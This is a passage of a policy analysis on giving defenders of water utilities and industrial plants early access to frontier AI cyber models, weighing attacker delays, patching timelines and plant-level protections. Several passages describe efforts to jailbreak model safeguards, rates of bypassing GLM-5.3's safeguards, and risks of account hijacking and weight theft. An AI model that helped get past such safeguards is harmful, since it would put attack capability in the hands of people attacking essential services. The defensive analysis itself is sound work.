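| Anthropic: Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Eleven founding partners that serve or equip plants | Frontier models, on-site engineers, threat research | Not stated at launch |
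| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders; all verified US government bodies | Tiered access to general-purpose models | Half price for US governments |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations approved for advanced work | Specialised cybersecurity models | Full price, including for governments |
| OpenAI: Frontline Defenders | Essential services and others with few resources | Subsidised Daybreak access, training and support | $1 billion commitment, mainly as product credit |
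| US government: Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators, voluntarily | Confirmed flaws and priorities for repair | No fee announced |

The small water utility could apply for Defense Access, Daybreak Blue and OpenAI's subsidy. If the town owns the utility, Anthropic's credits for local governments may be available too. Critics still consider access too narrow, partly because AI companies make most of the decisions about access themselves.

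### Who counts as a defender?

IAPS's definition depends on telling defenders from everyone else. A utility checking its own PLCs is easy to identify as a defender, but many of the people who look after industrial systems don't work for the organizations that own them.

IAPS includes managed security providers among the defenders that deserve priority. Approving a vendor that monitors the networks of 100 utilities could help all 100, but the vendor might then pass the model's abilities to someone the developer has never vetted.

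Anthropic lets approved vendors share the model's results with customers without giving them direct access to the model. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and a vendor needs further approval for each service it sells. In a managed service, the vendor's staff operate the model, review its output and give the customer a finished report or patch. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for products that customers use themselves, provided that customers cannot direct the model (for example, by writing their own instructions) or see its raw output.

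OpenAI similarly tells Daybreak users not to enable it for customer-facing applications or third-party access, but selected security companies can build its models into their products through a separate partner programme. The 100 utilities could therefore benefit from a model even if none of them can log in to it. This still fits IAPS's definition of differential access, which concerns access to capabilities and does not require every defender to have an account.

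Foreign utilities are a harder case because a government might force them to hand over their access, or might use the model for attacks itself. IAPS's two criteria don't depend on nationality, and a water company in another country protects people just as a US one does. But the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk of compelled access among the reasons for refusal, so whether a company qualifies could depend on where it operates.

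Some foreign organisations can get access, since Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 countries. But the US government takes part in the review for Specialized Access, so it has a say in whether a foreign power company can use the least restricted models to test its grid. OpenAI intends to extend its subsidy to partner countries, but the half-price agreement is only for US governments.

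A contractor who programs PLCs for several plants and logs in to them remotely may know the equipment better than the utilities' own staff and may be the only one able to repair it. But an attacker who took over the contractor's laptop could also reach all of those plants. The contractor therefore scores high on IAPS's measure of importance but may score low on its measure of security.

Under Anthropic's rules, the contractor's firm would need its own approval and then a second one to work for clients. It could not use a utility's Red Team account, because only members of the team named in the application can. OpenAI allows work on systems that a user has explicit permission to test, so a contractor with written permission from the plant could probably use Daybreak there, but could not share it with the plant's staff. Anthropic's published security conditions cover the accounts and devices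 that people use to run the model, but not the contractor's remote connection to the plant, which may be an easier way for an attacker to reach the pump.

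## The argument for giving defenders a head start

Programmes that give defenders a model before everyone else depend on an argument with five premises.

1. Attackers will get equally capable models only after a delay.
2. The models give defenders something they previously lacked.
3. Fixes reach plants before the delay ends.
4. Meanwhile, vetting and safeguards keep attackers from using the defenders' models.
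5. Access reaches the defenders who need it.

The conclusion is that plants will be safer if selected defenders get the models first than if everyone gets them at once.

A temporary lead can have a lasting benefit because a repaired flaw normally stays repaired. Suppose a PLC manufacturer finds a flaw and the small water utility installs the fix in month four. An attacker who gets an equally capable model in month five can no longer use that flaw against the utility. Defenders benefit when *a + f < d*, where *a* is how long they wait for access, *f* is how long they take to find a flaw and get the fix installed, and *d* is how long attackers wait for an equally capable model. If attackers wait five months and the manufacturer waits two, the manufacturer has three months to find the flaw and get the fix installed.

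### How long attackers have to wait

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. The first rivals arrived sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview in April, and by 23 June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber outscored its successor, Mythos 5, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

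OpenAI vets the users of its cyber models, so attackers have more to gain from open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that make it work. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, reached a similar result for one of the same models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of a Claude model released four months earlier.

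The Chinese company Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. By the end of September, Anthropic considered its head start over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic staff, that "those models have now arrived." Attackers had therefore waited less than five months from the start of Project Glasswing, and less than three months from Anthropic's estimate.

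It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of attacks on known software flaws, but this is weak evidence because the best models already score close to the maximum there. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on many benchmarks combined. GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview at building working attacks without matching it at everything.

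The evidence is better for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. There were too few successes to rank the two models, but there is no sign here that the open one is weaker. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

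The simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI warns that success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation. That caveat offers little reassurance for a water utility that has nobody monitoring its network.

The best current estimate is therefore a delay of about four to seven months for attackers who depend on open-weight models. A hostile state may not have to wait that long. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that such a state could develop its own models or copy a closed one by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

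The delay also starts again with each generation of models. Neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. Defenders who always have the newest model could stay several months ahead, but those who join late get a much shorter lead. A security team that first gained access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic merged its programmes in October had less than two months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

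### What defenders gained

Glasswing's roughly 50 original partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic. To show that Mythos Preview gave defenders something new, we would also need to know how many flaws the same people would have found with older tools and the same budget.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Finding a flaw means identifying a mistake in the code, while exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to crash the program or take control of it.

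Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some sceptics considered the two models equally good partly because of tests on an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The version that Glasswing partners received was clearly a big advance in exploitation.

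The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded, and the count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits, and other companies were also spending more on looking for flaws, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The startup AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

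Partners' experiences varied. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

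Curl is among the most thoroughly checked software in the world, so new flaws in it are unusually hard to find. Little-studied PLC software could well contain more flaws for a model to find, but neither Anthropic's total nor Epoch AI's count gives a separate figure for industrial products. Many of the counted flaws may still matter to a plant, because its engineers' workstations and data historians often run ordinary operating systems.

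Epoch AI concludes that defenders probably gained mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgements about which flaws were serious. This helps because an engineer with 200 reports to check needs to know which are real. A model that can build a working attack can also prove that a flaw is dangerous.

The review is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the model away from attackers than for the claim that defenders needed it. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in the skill attackers need most. If older models could already find many of the flaws, utilities and manufacturers could have started looking for them without waiting for an invitation to Glasswing.

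### Keeping attackers out

A head start gives defenders little advantage if attackers can use the same model. Attackers might steal its weights, take over an approved account, or bypass the public version's safeguards. Someone with legitimate access might also misuse the model.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) listed leaks, theft, copying by distillation and disloyal insiders among the dangers. Stolen weights would be the worst of these, because OpenAI could not shut down a thief's copy. It can close a hijacked account, but only after noticing the hijacking. The chance of at least one hijacking rises quickly as more organisations are approved. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account during the head start, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The 1% is invented,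 but the calculation shows why vetting each member carefully is not enough.

Approved users are hard to police. If a consultant asks the model for help breaking into a utility's network, the AI company can read the requests, but it cannot easily tell whether the utility agreed to the test. OpenAI monitors approved users and reduces or removes their access when it detects abuse.

When developers release a model to the general public, they have to rely mainly on safeguards built into the product. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It nevertheless released Fable 5, a filtered model, a week later.

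Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains how the company justified that release. Anthropic, testers from two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected someone eventually would, and doubted any company could prevent every jailbreak. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate any that occurred.

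This was a lower standard than the one Anthropic had described a week earlier, when it wanted safeguards that would prevent misuse. It may still be reasonable, but the safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic admits that many users found them too broad.

Later tests suggest that safeguards do make a difference. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. But Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. Tests of simple techniques are also weak evidence of what a determined expert could do, and the intruder at the Monterrey water utility had used ordinary commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

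Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But a user who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can often reverse the training. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's attack tasks. Good safeguards on a closed model therefore keep its abilities from attackers only until an open-weight model matches them.

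### When the government suspended access

Defenders can also lose access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer worldwide, but its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

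The government was worried that hostile users could jailbreak the models. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details, and the evidence consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

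On 26 June, the government partly lifted the suspension, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities future frontier models for testing before release. The company also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is.

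The 18 days without access would use up about 12% of a five-month head start. The partial restoration did not include foreign defenders, so they fared worse than those in the selected US group. Attackers using other models lost no access. The utility in the tank example would have seen no immediate effect, since its pump and float switch do not need a frontier model. A manufacturer halfway through checking its PLC software with Mythos 5 would have had to stop or switch to another model.

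Defenders who depend on these models should therefore keep their findings on their own systems and have a second supplier ready. An open-weight model is a good backup because the provider cannot change or withdraw it once it is in use. AISI lists this as a benefit of open-weight models, but for the same reason worries about attackers having them.

### Who gets left out

Critics object that a few AI companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. Z.ai made this complaint when it launched a competing product, GLM-5.3, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Ee and Kraprayoon, who coined the term "differential access" and support the idea, share some of this concern. They write that restricted access divides organisations into haves and have-nots and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about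 its model.

Anthropic replies that the restrictions were temporary. It said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it was working on safeguards to make wider release possible. The programmes have since grown a good deal, but applicants still need a company's approval, and the growth came too late to give many of them much of a head start.

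The shortage of automation manufacturers among Glasswing's partners is a more serious problem for industrial plants, because usually only the manufacturer of a programmable logic controller (PLC) can fix a flaw in its internal software. None of the original named partners made PLCs. A single manufacturer with early access could protect thousands of small utilities without the utilities having to use the model.

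Anthropic began to respond with its June expansion, which brought in hardware companies, and its October programme for critical infrastructure, which includes Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Siemens, whose controllers the NSA warned about in August, is not a founding partner of that programme, although it could have access by another route.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access to a model is of little use to a small utility that lacks skilled staff, money or the ability to supervise a new tool without disrupting the plant. They call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations", which run critical systems but chronically underspend on security. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and fragmented market.

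OpenAI agreed in April that many small water utilities could not run a frontier cyber model themselves. It planned to reach them through intermediaries, including managed security providers, industry organisations, major vendors and programmes supported by CISA. Its later offer of training and credits goes further, but someone at the utility still has to read the results and act on them. If a model finds 40 weaknesses at a plant with one part-time IT technician, the most useful help may come from someone who can say which three to fix this week.

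This is the weakest of the four premises so far. The large software companies that received Mythos Preview first were sensible choices for protecting browsers and operating systems, which plants also use, but they were poor substitutes for the firms that make PLCs and the people who maintain them.

### Narrow, broad or government-led release

There is a good case for narrow release when no other model is as capable. A company can admit more users later, but it cannot recall a model once others have copied it. A few major vendors can also fix flaws in software that billions of people use. For these reasons, Project Glasswing was a reasonable choice in April, even if Anthropic somewhat overestimated how long the advantage would last.

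OpenAI argued that month for *broad release with graded safeguards*, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more permissive models, and called this "controlled acceleration". It argued that advanced cyber abilities would almost certainly spread around the world and that attackers could already do harm with weaker models, so limiting defence to a few selected organisations would waste time. The later evidence about the delay fits this argument well. But a broad programme also creates more accounts to hijack and more users to monitor, so it depends heavily on the developer noticing abuse.

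Z.ai went further by publishing GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of testing with vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Two weeks is too short a head start to be useful to most defenders, though the release did give small teams a strong model they could run privately.

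Ee and Kraprayoon favour a government-led effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The government would decide which defenders needed help first, starting with essential services such as water, energy, transport and communications. National laboratories would supply simulated control systems for testing AI tools safely, and engineers would then help utilities install the tools. As a smaller precedent, a US research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital equipment.

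A government is better placed than an AI company to judge which towns would suffer most from losing their water, and it can pay for help that no company would find profitable. But the government also decided who had access in the June suspension. It gave little public explanation, cut off foreign defenders and then chose which American organisations would get Mythos 5 back first. A government programme would need published criteria and a way to appeal, or it would repeat the gatekeeping that critics dislike in AI companies.

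How widely to release a model depends on how far ahead it is of the models attackers can use. Narrow release makes most sense in the first months, when attackers have nothing comparable. Now that anyone can download a model comparable to Mythos 5, keeping Mythos 5 from ordinary defenders does much less to stop attackers. The case for restriction is stronger for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can complete attacks that Kimi cannot. Under any of these policies, small utilities would benefit from government help with staff and installation, because a model cannot do physical work such as replacing a PLC at a pumping station.

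## From finding a flaw to protecting a plant

Early access to a frontier model protects a plant only if fixes reach the plant before attackers have an equally capable model. So far, defenders have used these models mainly for the early steps of rehearsing known attacks and searching software for flaws. The later steps happen at the plant and take much longer.

### What defenders have done with frontier models

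When a utility suffers a cyberattack, other utilities usually learn about it from a written description. They can't tell whether their own defences would have stopped it until someone rebuilds the attack and runs it against a test system. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and a company that has paid for the work has little incentive to share it.

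In summer 2025, PNNL tried to speed this up with ALOHA, a program that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to rebuild attacks. A person types in a description of an attack, and ALOHA works out the steps and runs them on an isolated test system. If a step fails, it tries another way. Defenders then strengthen the system and run the attack again. On a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant, ALOHA replayed an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. PNNL estimated that this would normally take several weeks.

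This is good evidence that a model can make rehearsals quick enough to repeat. The second run is often more useful than the first, because defenders learn from it whether their repair worked. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, PNNL's Kristopher Willis gives another example, which involves turning a ransomware gang's leaked manual of 30 or 40 pages into working tests. This had taken a person 20 to 30 days, and Willis says ALOHA can do it in about an hour.

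The size of the time saving is uncertain. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* attributes the comparison to PNNL's estimate, and nobody reports timing human experts on the same task. The researchers had also prepared software tools for some of the steps. One tool, for getting past a Windows security feature, sometimes failed, and in one run Claude switched to a different known method. That was resourceful, but Claude was still reproducing an attack that someone had already described, so the test does not show that ALOHA could anticipate a new one.

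The three hours also cover only the reconstruction of the attack. None of the three accounts gives the time needed to strengthen the plant afterwards or the number of attacks the stronger defences stopped.

Other companies have started looking for flaws in industrial software. Dragos joined Project Glasswing to test its own products with Claude Mythos Preview. Nozomi, which also sells industrial security software, joined in July and planned similar work on its own platform (Willing, 2026, *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Both companies announced their own plans and gave no results. Their products monitor industrial networks, so a flaw in one could give an attacker a useful position, but fixing it would not fix flaws in the PLCs on those networks. Nozomi's founder, Moreno Carullo, complained that industrial systems were still "missing from the picture" in discussions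 of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

After the summer's attacks on US water systems, OpenAI gave help directly to states and utilities. By OpenAI's account, teams used its credits and technical assistance to review code and system settings, check findings, develop patches and confirm that the fixes worked, without interrupting water service. OpenAI doesn't say how many utilities took part or what they fixed. A utility can correct its own settings and scripts but usually can't repair a PLC's internal software, so much of this work was probably on settings and scripts.

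### One flaw, from discovery to the pump

Suppose the manufacturer of the small water plant's PLC uses a frontier model to review the device's internal software. The model reports a flaw that would let anyone on the network change the set points without a password.

An engineer at the manufacturer first has to reproduce the flaw on a real PLC to confirm it, and find out which other products share the faulty code. A model can speed up both tasks. The engineers then write a patch and test it on every affected version, because a patch that slows the control loop could cause more trouble than the flaw. A model may write the patch in minutes, but the tests still need hardware and time.

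Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old software with the new to work out what the manufacturer fixed. The specialists who spoke to Alspach expect attackers to use AI for this. Plants that haven't installed the patch are therefore in more danger for a while after its release. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) puts the "time-to-exploit" at under one day in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018. That figure is not specific to industrial equipment, and all three authors work for a firm that sells industrial security, but the downward trend is hard to dispute.

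The utility now has to find out that it owns an affected PLC. This is easy if someone keeps a list of every device and its software version, and slow if the only record is a label inside a locked cabinet. The utility should then test the patch on a spare PLC, if it has one. Solsona Zea and colleagues note that changes to industrial equipment need approval from operations, safety and maintenance staff, and often from quality and compliance teams too.

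Installation then has to wait for a maintenance window, when the plant can safely stop. At many plants these windows are months apart, and some plants have only one a year. The small water plant has an easier time because its tank can supply the town while the pump is stopped. With 3 metres of water in the tank, the supply lasts three hours at ordinary afternoon demand. In that time, a technician has to save the PLC's program, load the new software, restart the PLC and check the set points. If the restart fails, the technician also needs time to restore the old version, or someone has to run the pump by hand.

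Researchers have looked for ways to patch without stopping the plant. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a tool that finds flaws in a plant's control program, in most cases in under a minute, and corrects the program in the PLC's memory while it runs. In a test with a simulated desalination plant, the PLC had enough idle time between control cycles to make the change. But the tool repairs the program that a plant's engineers write, and the flaw in this example is in the manufacturer's software underneath. The tool also needs deep access to the PLC's operating system, which many manufacturers would be reluctant to allow.

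### How long patching takes

Most measurements of these delays predate frontier models, and each covers only part of the journey.

*Talos* (2017) examined ordinary software and found that developers released patches on average about a month and a half after a flaw became known. They fixed 43% of the flaws within a week but took more than a month to fix another third.

The best evidence on how quickly plants install patches is *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang and colleagues, 2017), which tracked more than 100,000 internet-connected industrial devices. Fewer than 30% had moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's announcement. The study is old, and internet-connected devices may not be typical, but the usual reason for delay is still the wait for a scheduled outage.

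Fixes can take months to reach even phones, which, unlike PLCs, can install updates overnight without an engineer's approval. *Aftershock* (2026) followed flaws in Linux, the software at the core of Android phones. In its small sample, the fixes that reached Google's Pixel phones arrived a median of 181 days after Linux developers had released them, and nine other combinations of flaw and phone remained unpatched.

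A simple model shows how these delays use up a head start. Suppose a patch appears *d* months after the head start begins, and plants then patch half of the remaining devices every *h* months. When the head start ends after *L* months, the share of devices still exposed is

2^(−(*L* − *d*)/*h*)

The exponent counts how many times the exposed share has halved since the patch appeared. (If the patch arrives after the head start has ended, the share is simply 100%.)

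If the head start is nine months, the middle of Anthropic's June estimate, and the patch takes two months, seven months are left for installation. With a half-life *h* of one month, the exposed share halves seven times and falls to 0.8%. If *h* is 12 months, 67% of the devices are still exposed when the head start ends. The second column of results uses five months, which is closer to the time attackers actually had to wait.

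| Half-life of unpatched devices | Still exposed after a 9-month head start | Still exposed after a 5-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 3.8 months | 28% | 58% |
| 6 months | 45% | 71% |
| 12 months | 67% | 84% |

These half-lives are illustrative, though the 3.8 months has some basis in Wang and colleagues. If fewer than 30% of devices get a patch within 60 days and the rate stays constant, the half-life is at least that long. It could well be longer, because the quickest plants patch first and leave the slower ones.

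In this model, slow plants would gain least from quicker discovery and patch-writing, the steps that AI speeds up most. Suppose AI cuts the wait for a patch from two months to two weeks. With a half-life of one month, which might suit a web browser, this reduces the exposed share by about 65%. With a half-life of 12 months, it reduces the share by only 8%, from 67% to 61% in the nine-month case. Extending the head start by three months would instead reduce the share from 67% to 56%, and halving the half-life would reduce it to 45%. Slow plants would therefore gain more from extra technicians, spare PLCs to test on, and more frequent maintenance windows.

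Real patching is less smooth than in this model. If each plant shut down once a year, on dates spread evenly across the calendar, and always installed the latest patches, 42% of devices would still be exposed after seven months and none after twelve. The model also covers only one flaw. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first two months, and even if only a few dozen affect a given plant, a technician with one short maintenance window may have to choose which to fix.

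### When no patch will come

Some devices never get a patch because their manufacturers have stopped supporting them. Solsona Zea and colleagues describe plants that depend on one vendor's internal software for 15 to 30 years, and they think a significant share of installed devices may no longer have any support.

If a fraction *u* of devices can never get a patch, the exposed share cannot fall below *u*, and the formula becomes *u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−(*L* − *d*)/*h*). With *u* at 20% (an invented figure), even the fastest plants in the table would have about 21% of their devices exposed after nine months, and a longer head start would barely reduce that share.

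A model might eventually lower this floor. In Forescout's test, Claude helped interpret a copy of a PLC's internal software, so an outside firm could perhaps use a model to write an unofficial patch for an abandoned device. But the utility would then be running its pump on software the manufacturer had never tested, and few safety managers would agree to that.

Plants could replace old devices instead, but they depend heavily on their suppliers. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports a survey of 696 industrial security practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 58% said they would be out of operation within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely.

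Other weaknesses come from a device's design rather than from mistakes in its code. A PLC may obey any correctly formed command because its protocol was designed without a check on who sent it. Engineers call such a protocol *insecure by design*. A frontier model searching the PLC's software may find no bug to fix, yet an attacker who reaches the PLC can still stop the pump. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, the attacking models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, so a head start in finding flaws would have done little against that kind of attack.

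### Keeping attackers away from the device

When nobody can patch a weakness, plants use compensating measures, which make the weakness harder to exploit or less harmful. They can use measures such as monitoring the network for intruders and preventing attackers from reaching the vulnerable device.

The model can also account for isolation. An attacker needs both an unpatched device and a way to reach it, so if the two are independent, their shares multiply. In the slow case above, 67% of devices remain unpatched. If attackers can reach only one in ten of them, the share in danger falls to 6.7%. To get the same result by patching alone, plants would need to cut the half-life from 12 months to less than two. Isolation also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet and protocol weaknesses that no patch will fix.

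The cheapest way to protect a plant is to take its devices off the internet. Dozens of US water systems had disclosed intrusions in early August, and by October hackers had attacked hundreds. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, writes that much of the affected equipment should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. Patches would not have fixed any of these problems, and a utility could have corrected the first two without AI.

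Yet the number of exposed devices has been rising for years. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 of them over four years and asked why the large-scale attacks that researchers kept predicting had not happened, even though the number of vulnerable devices was growing. In *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting*, Bitsight gives a more recent total and warns that it could reach 200,000 within a year. Bitsight sells security services, and such counts depend on how searchers identify a device, but both sources report growth.

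A model can help a utility search for its own exposed devices and explain what each one does. Disconnecting them is often harder, because someone relies on the connection. If a contractor adjusts a pump from home, a utility that disconnects the pump's PLC has to set up a safer route, such as a guarded computer that checks the contractor's identity, limits the length of each session and records it.

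*Segmentation* divides a network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except what the plant needs. At the water plant, the operator screen and the engineer's workstation could reach the PLC, but the billing computer could not. An intruder who got into the billing computer would need another step to reach the pump.

Segmentation takes much more work at a large plant. According to Solsona Zea and colleagues, most industrial sites still lack a proper division between office and plant networks. Engineers first have to learn which devices communicate, including the "one undocumented PLC in a cabinet" that may control half the plant, and they may need to read old PLC programs to find connections that nobody wrote down. A frontier model could probably save weeks, since it can read thousands of pages of code and traffic records and draft firewall rules. A tool like ALOHA could then test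 those rules by attacking a simulation of the new network. But a wrong rule could cut off a PLC that the plant needs, so engineers would still have to introduce the rules gradually and be ready to undo them.

AI may make rare systems easier to defend as well as to attack. Wieczorek, who thinks AI makes these systems worth attacking, also told Alspach that security companies used to find it very hard to build products for them, and that AI agents now make this work practical.

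Some practitioners doubt that plants can follow this advice. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the recommendations include protection for old systems that nobody can patch and better funding for operators with few resources.

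John Strand, who owns the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that all of this was good advice that plants had needed 15 or 20 years ago. He argues that some old systems can't be replaced easily, and that isolating others from the network would cause serious operational problems. Strand is right about segmentation at complicated plants, where the work can take years. His objection is weaker for a small utility whose PLC is on the open internet with a default password. The coalition's call for funding also addresses part of his objection, because lack of money and staff is one reason the work hasn't happened.

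### Running the plant by hand

If isolation fails, a plant can limit the damage by running without its computers. At the small water plant, someone would have to measure the depth with a tape and switch the pump on and off by hand. At afternoon demand the pump starts every hour and a half, so a person would have to start and stop it about 16 times a day. Two people could manage this for a weekend, but four technicians could not do it for a utility with 30 such stations.

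In the SANS survey, only 15% of practitioners thought their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than two days. Another 34% believed they could partly manage it, and 40% could not say.

Security leaders were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep operating if attackers took over the whole office network, including 62% who counted on manual controls as a temporary measure. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the two groups answered different questions and the sample of leaders was smaller. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests of their defences, and Jason Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, cautions against treating untested assumptions as capabilities. The leaders also said that only 58% of their discussion-based exercises required plant managers and front-line staff, who would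 have to do the work.

Manual operation also depends on knowledge that may not be written down. In the same survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Before any attack happens, a model could interview the veterans, compare their answers with the plant's drawings and draft instructions for running each pump by hand. Staff would then have to practise with the instructions at the pump and keep a paper copy in case the computers are down.

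### Putting the worst outcomes out of reach

Engineers can also change the plant so that an attacker who controls every computer still can't cause the worst outcome. Idaho National Laboratory's method for doing this is called Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering. As Steffenson describes it, engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the plant delivers them, and redesign it so that no digital command can cause the worst failures. The aim is to limit the damage, and most of the plant can stay connected.

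The water tank could overflow or run empty, and the existing float switch prevents only the overflow. An attacker can drain the tank in a few hours by keeping the pump off or by feeding the PLC a false high reading.

A second float could start the pump if the water falls to 1 metre, which leaves the town an hour's supply at afternoon demand. It would need its own wire to the pump, and a hand switch so that staff can work on the pump safely. An attacker could also switch the pump on and off until the motor overheats. A simple timer relay that enforces a few minutes' rest between starts would prevent that. With these three devices, an attacker could still annoy the staff and disrupt the normal cycle, but could not easily overflow the tank, empty it or burn out the motor from a keyboard.

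These protections don't depend on a patch or on anyone noticing the attack, and they still work after attackers get a better model. They also help against accidental faults. If the pump's stop signal fails because of a worn switch or a bad software update, the float still works.

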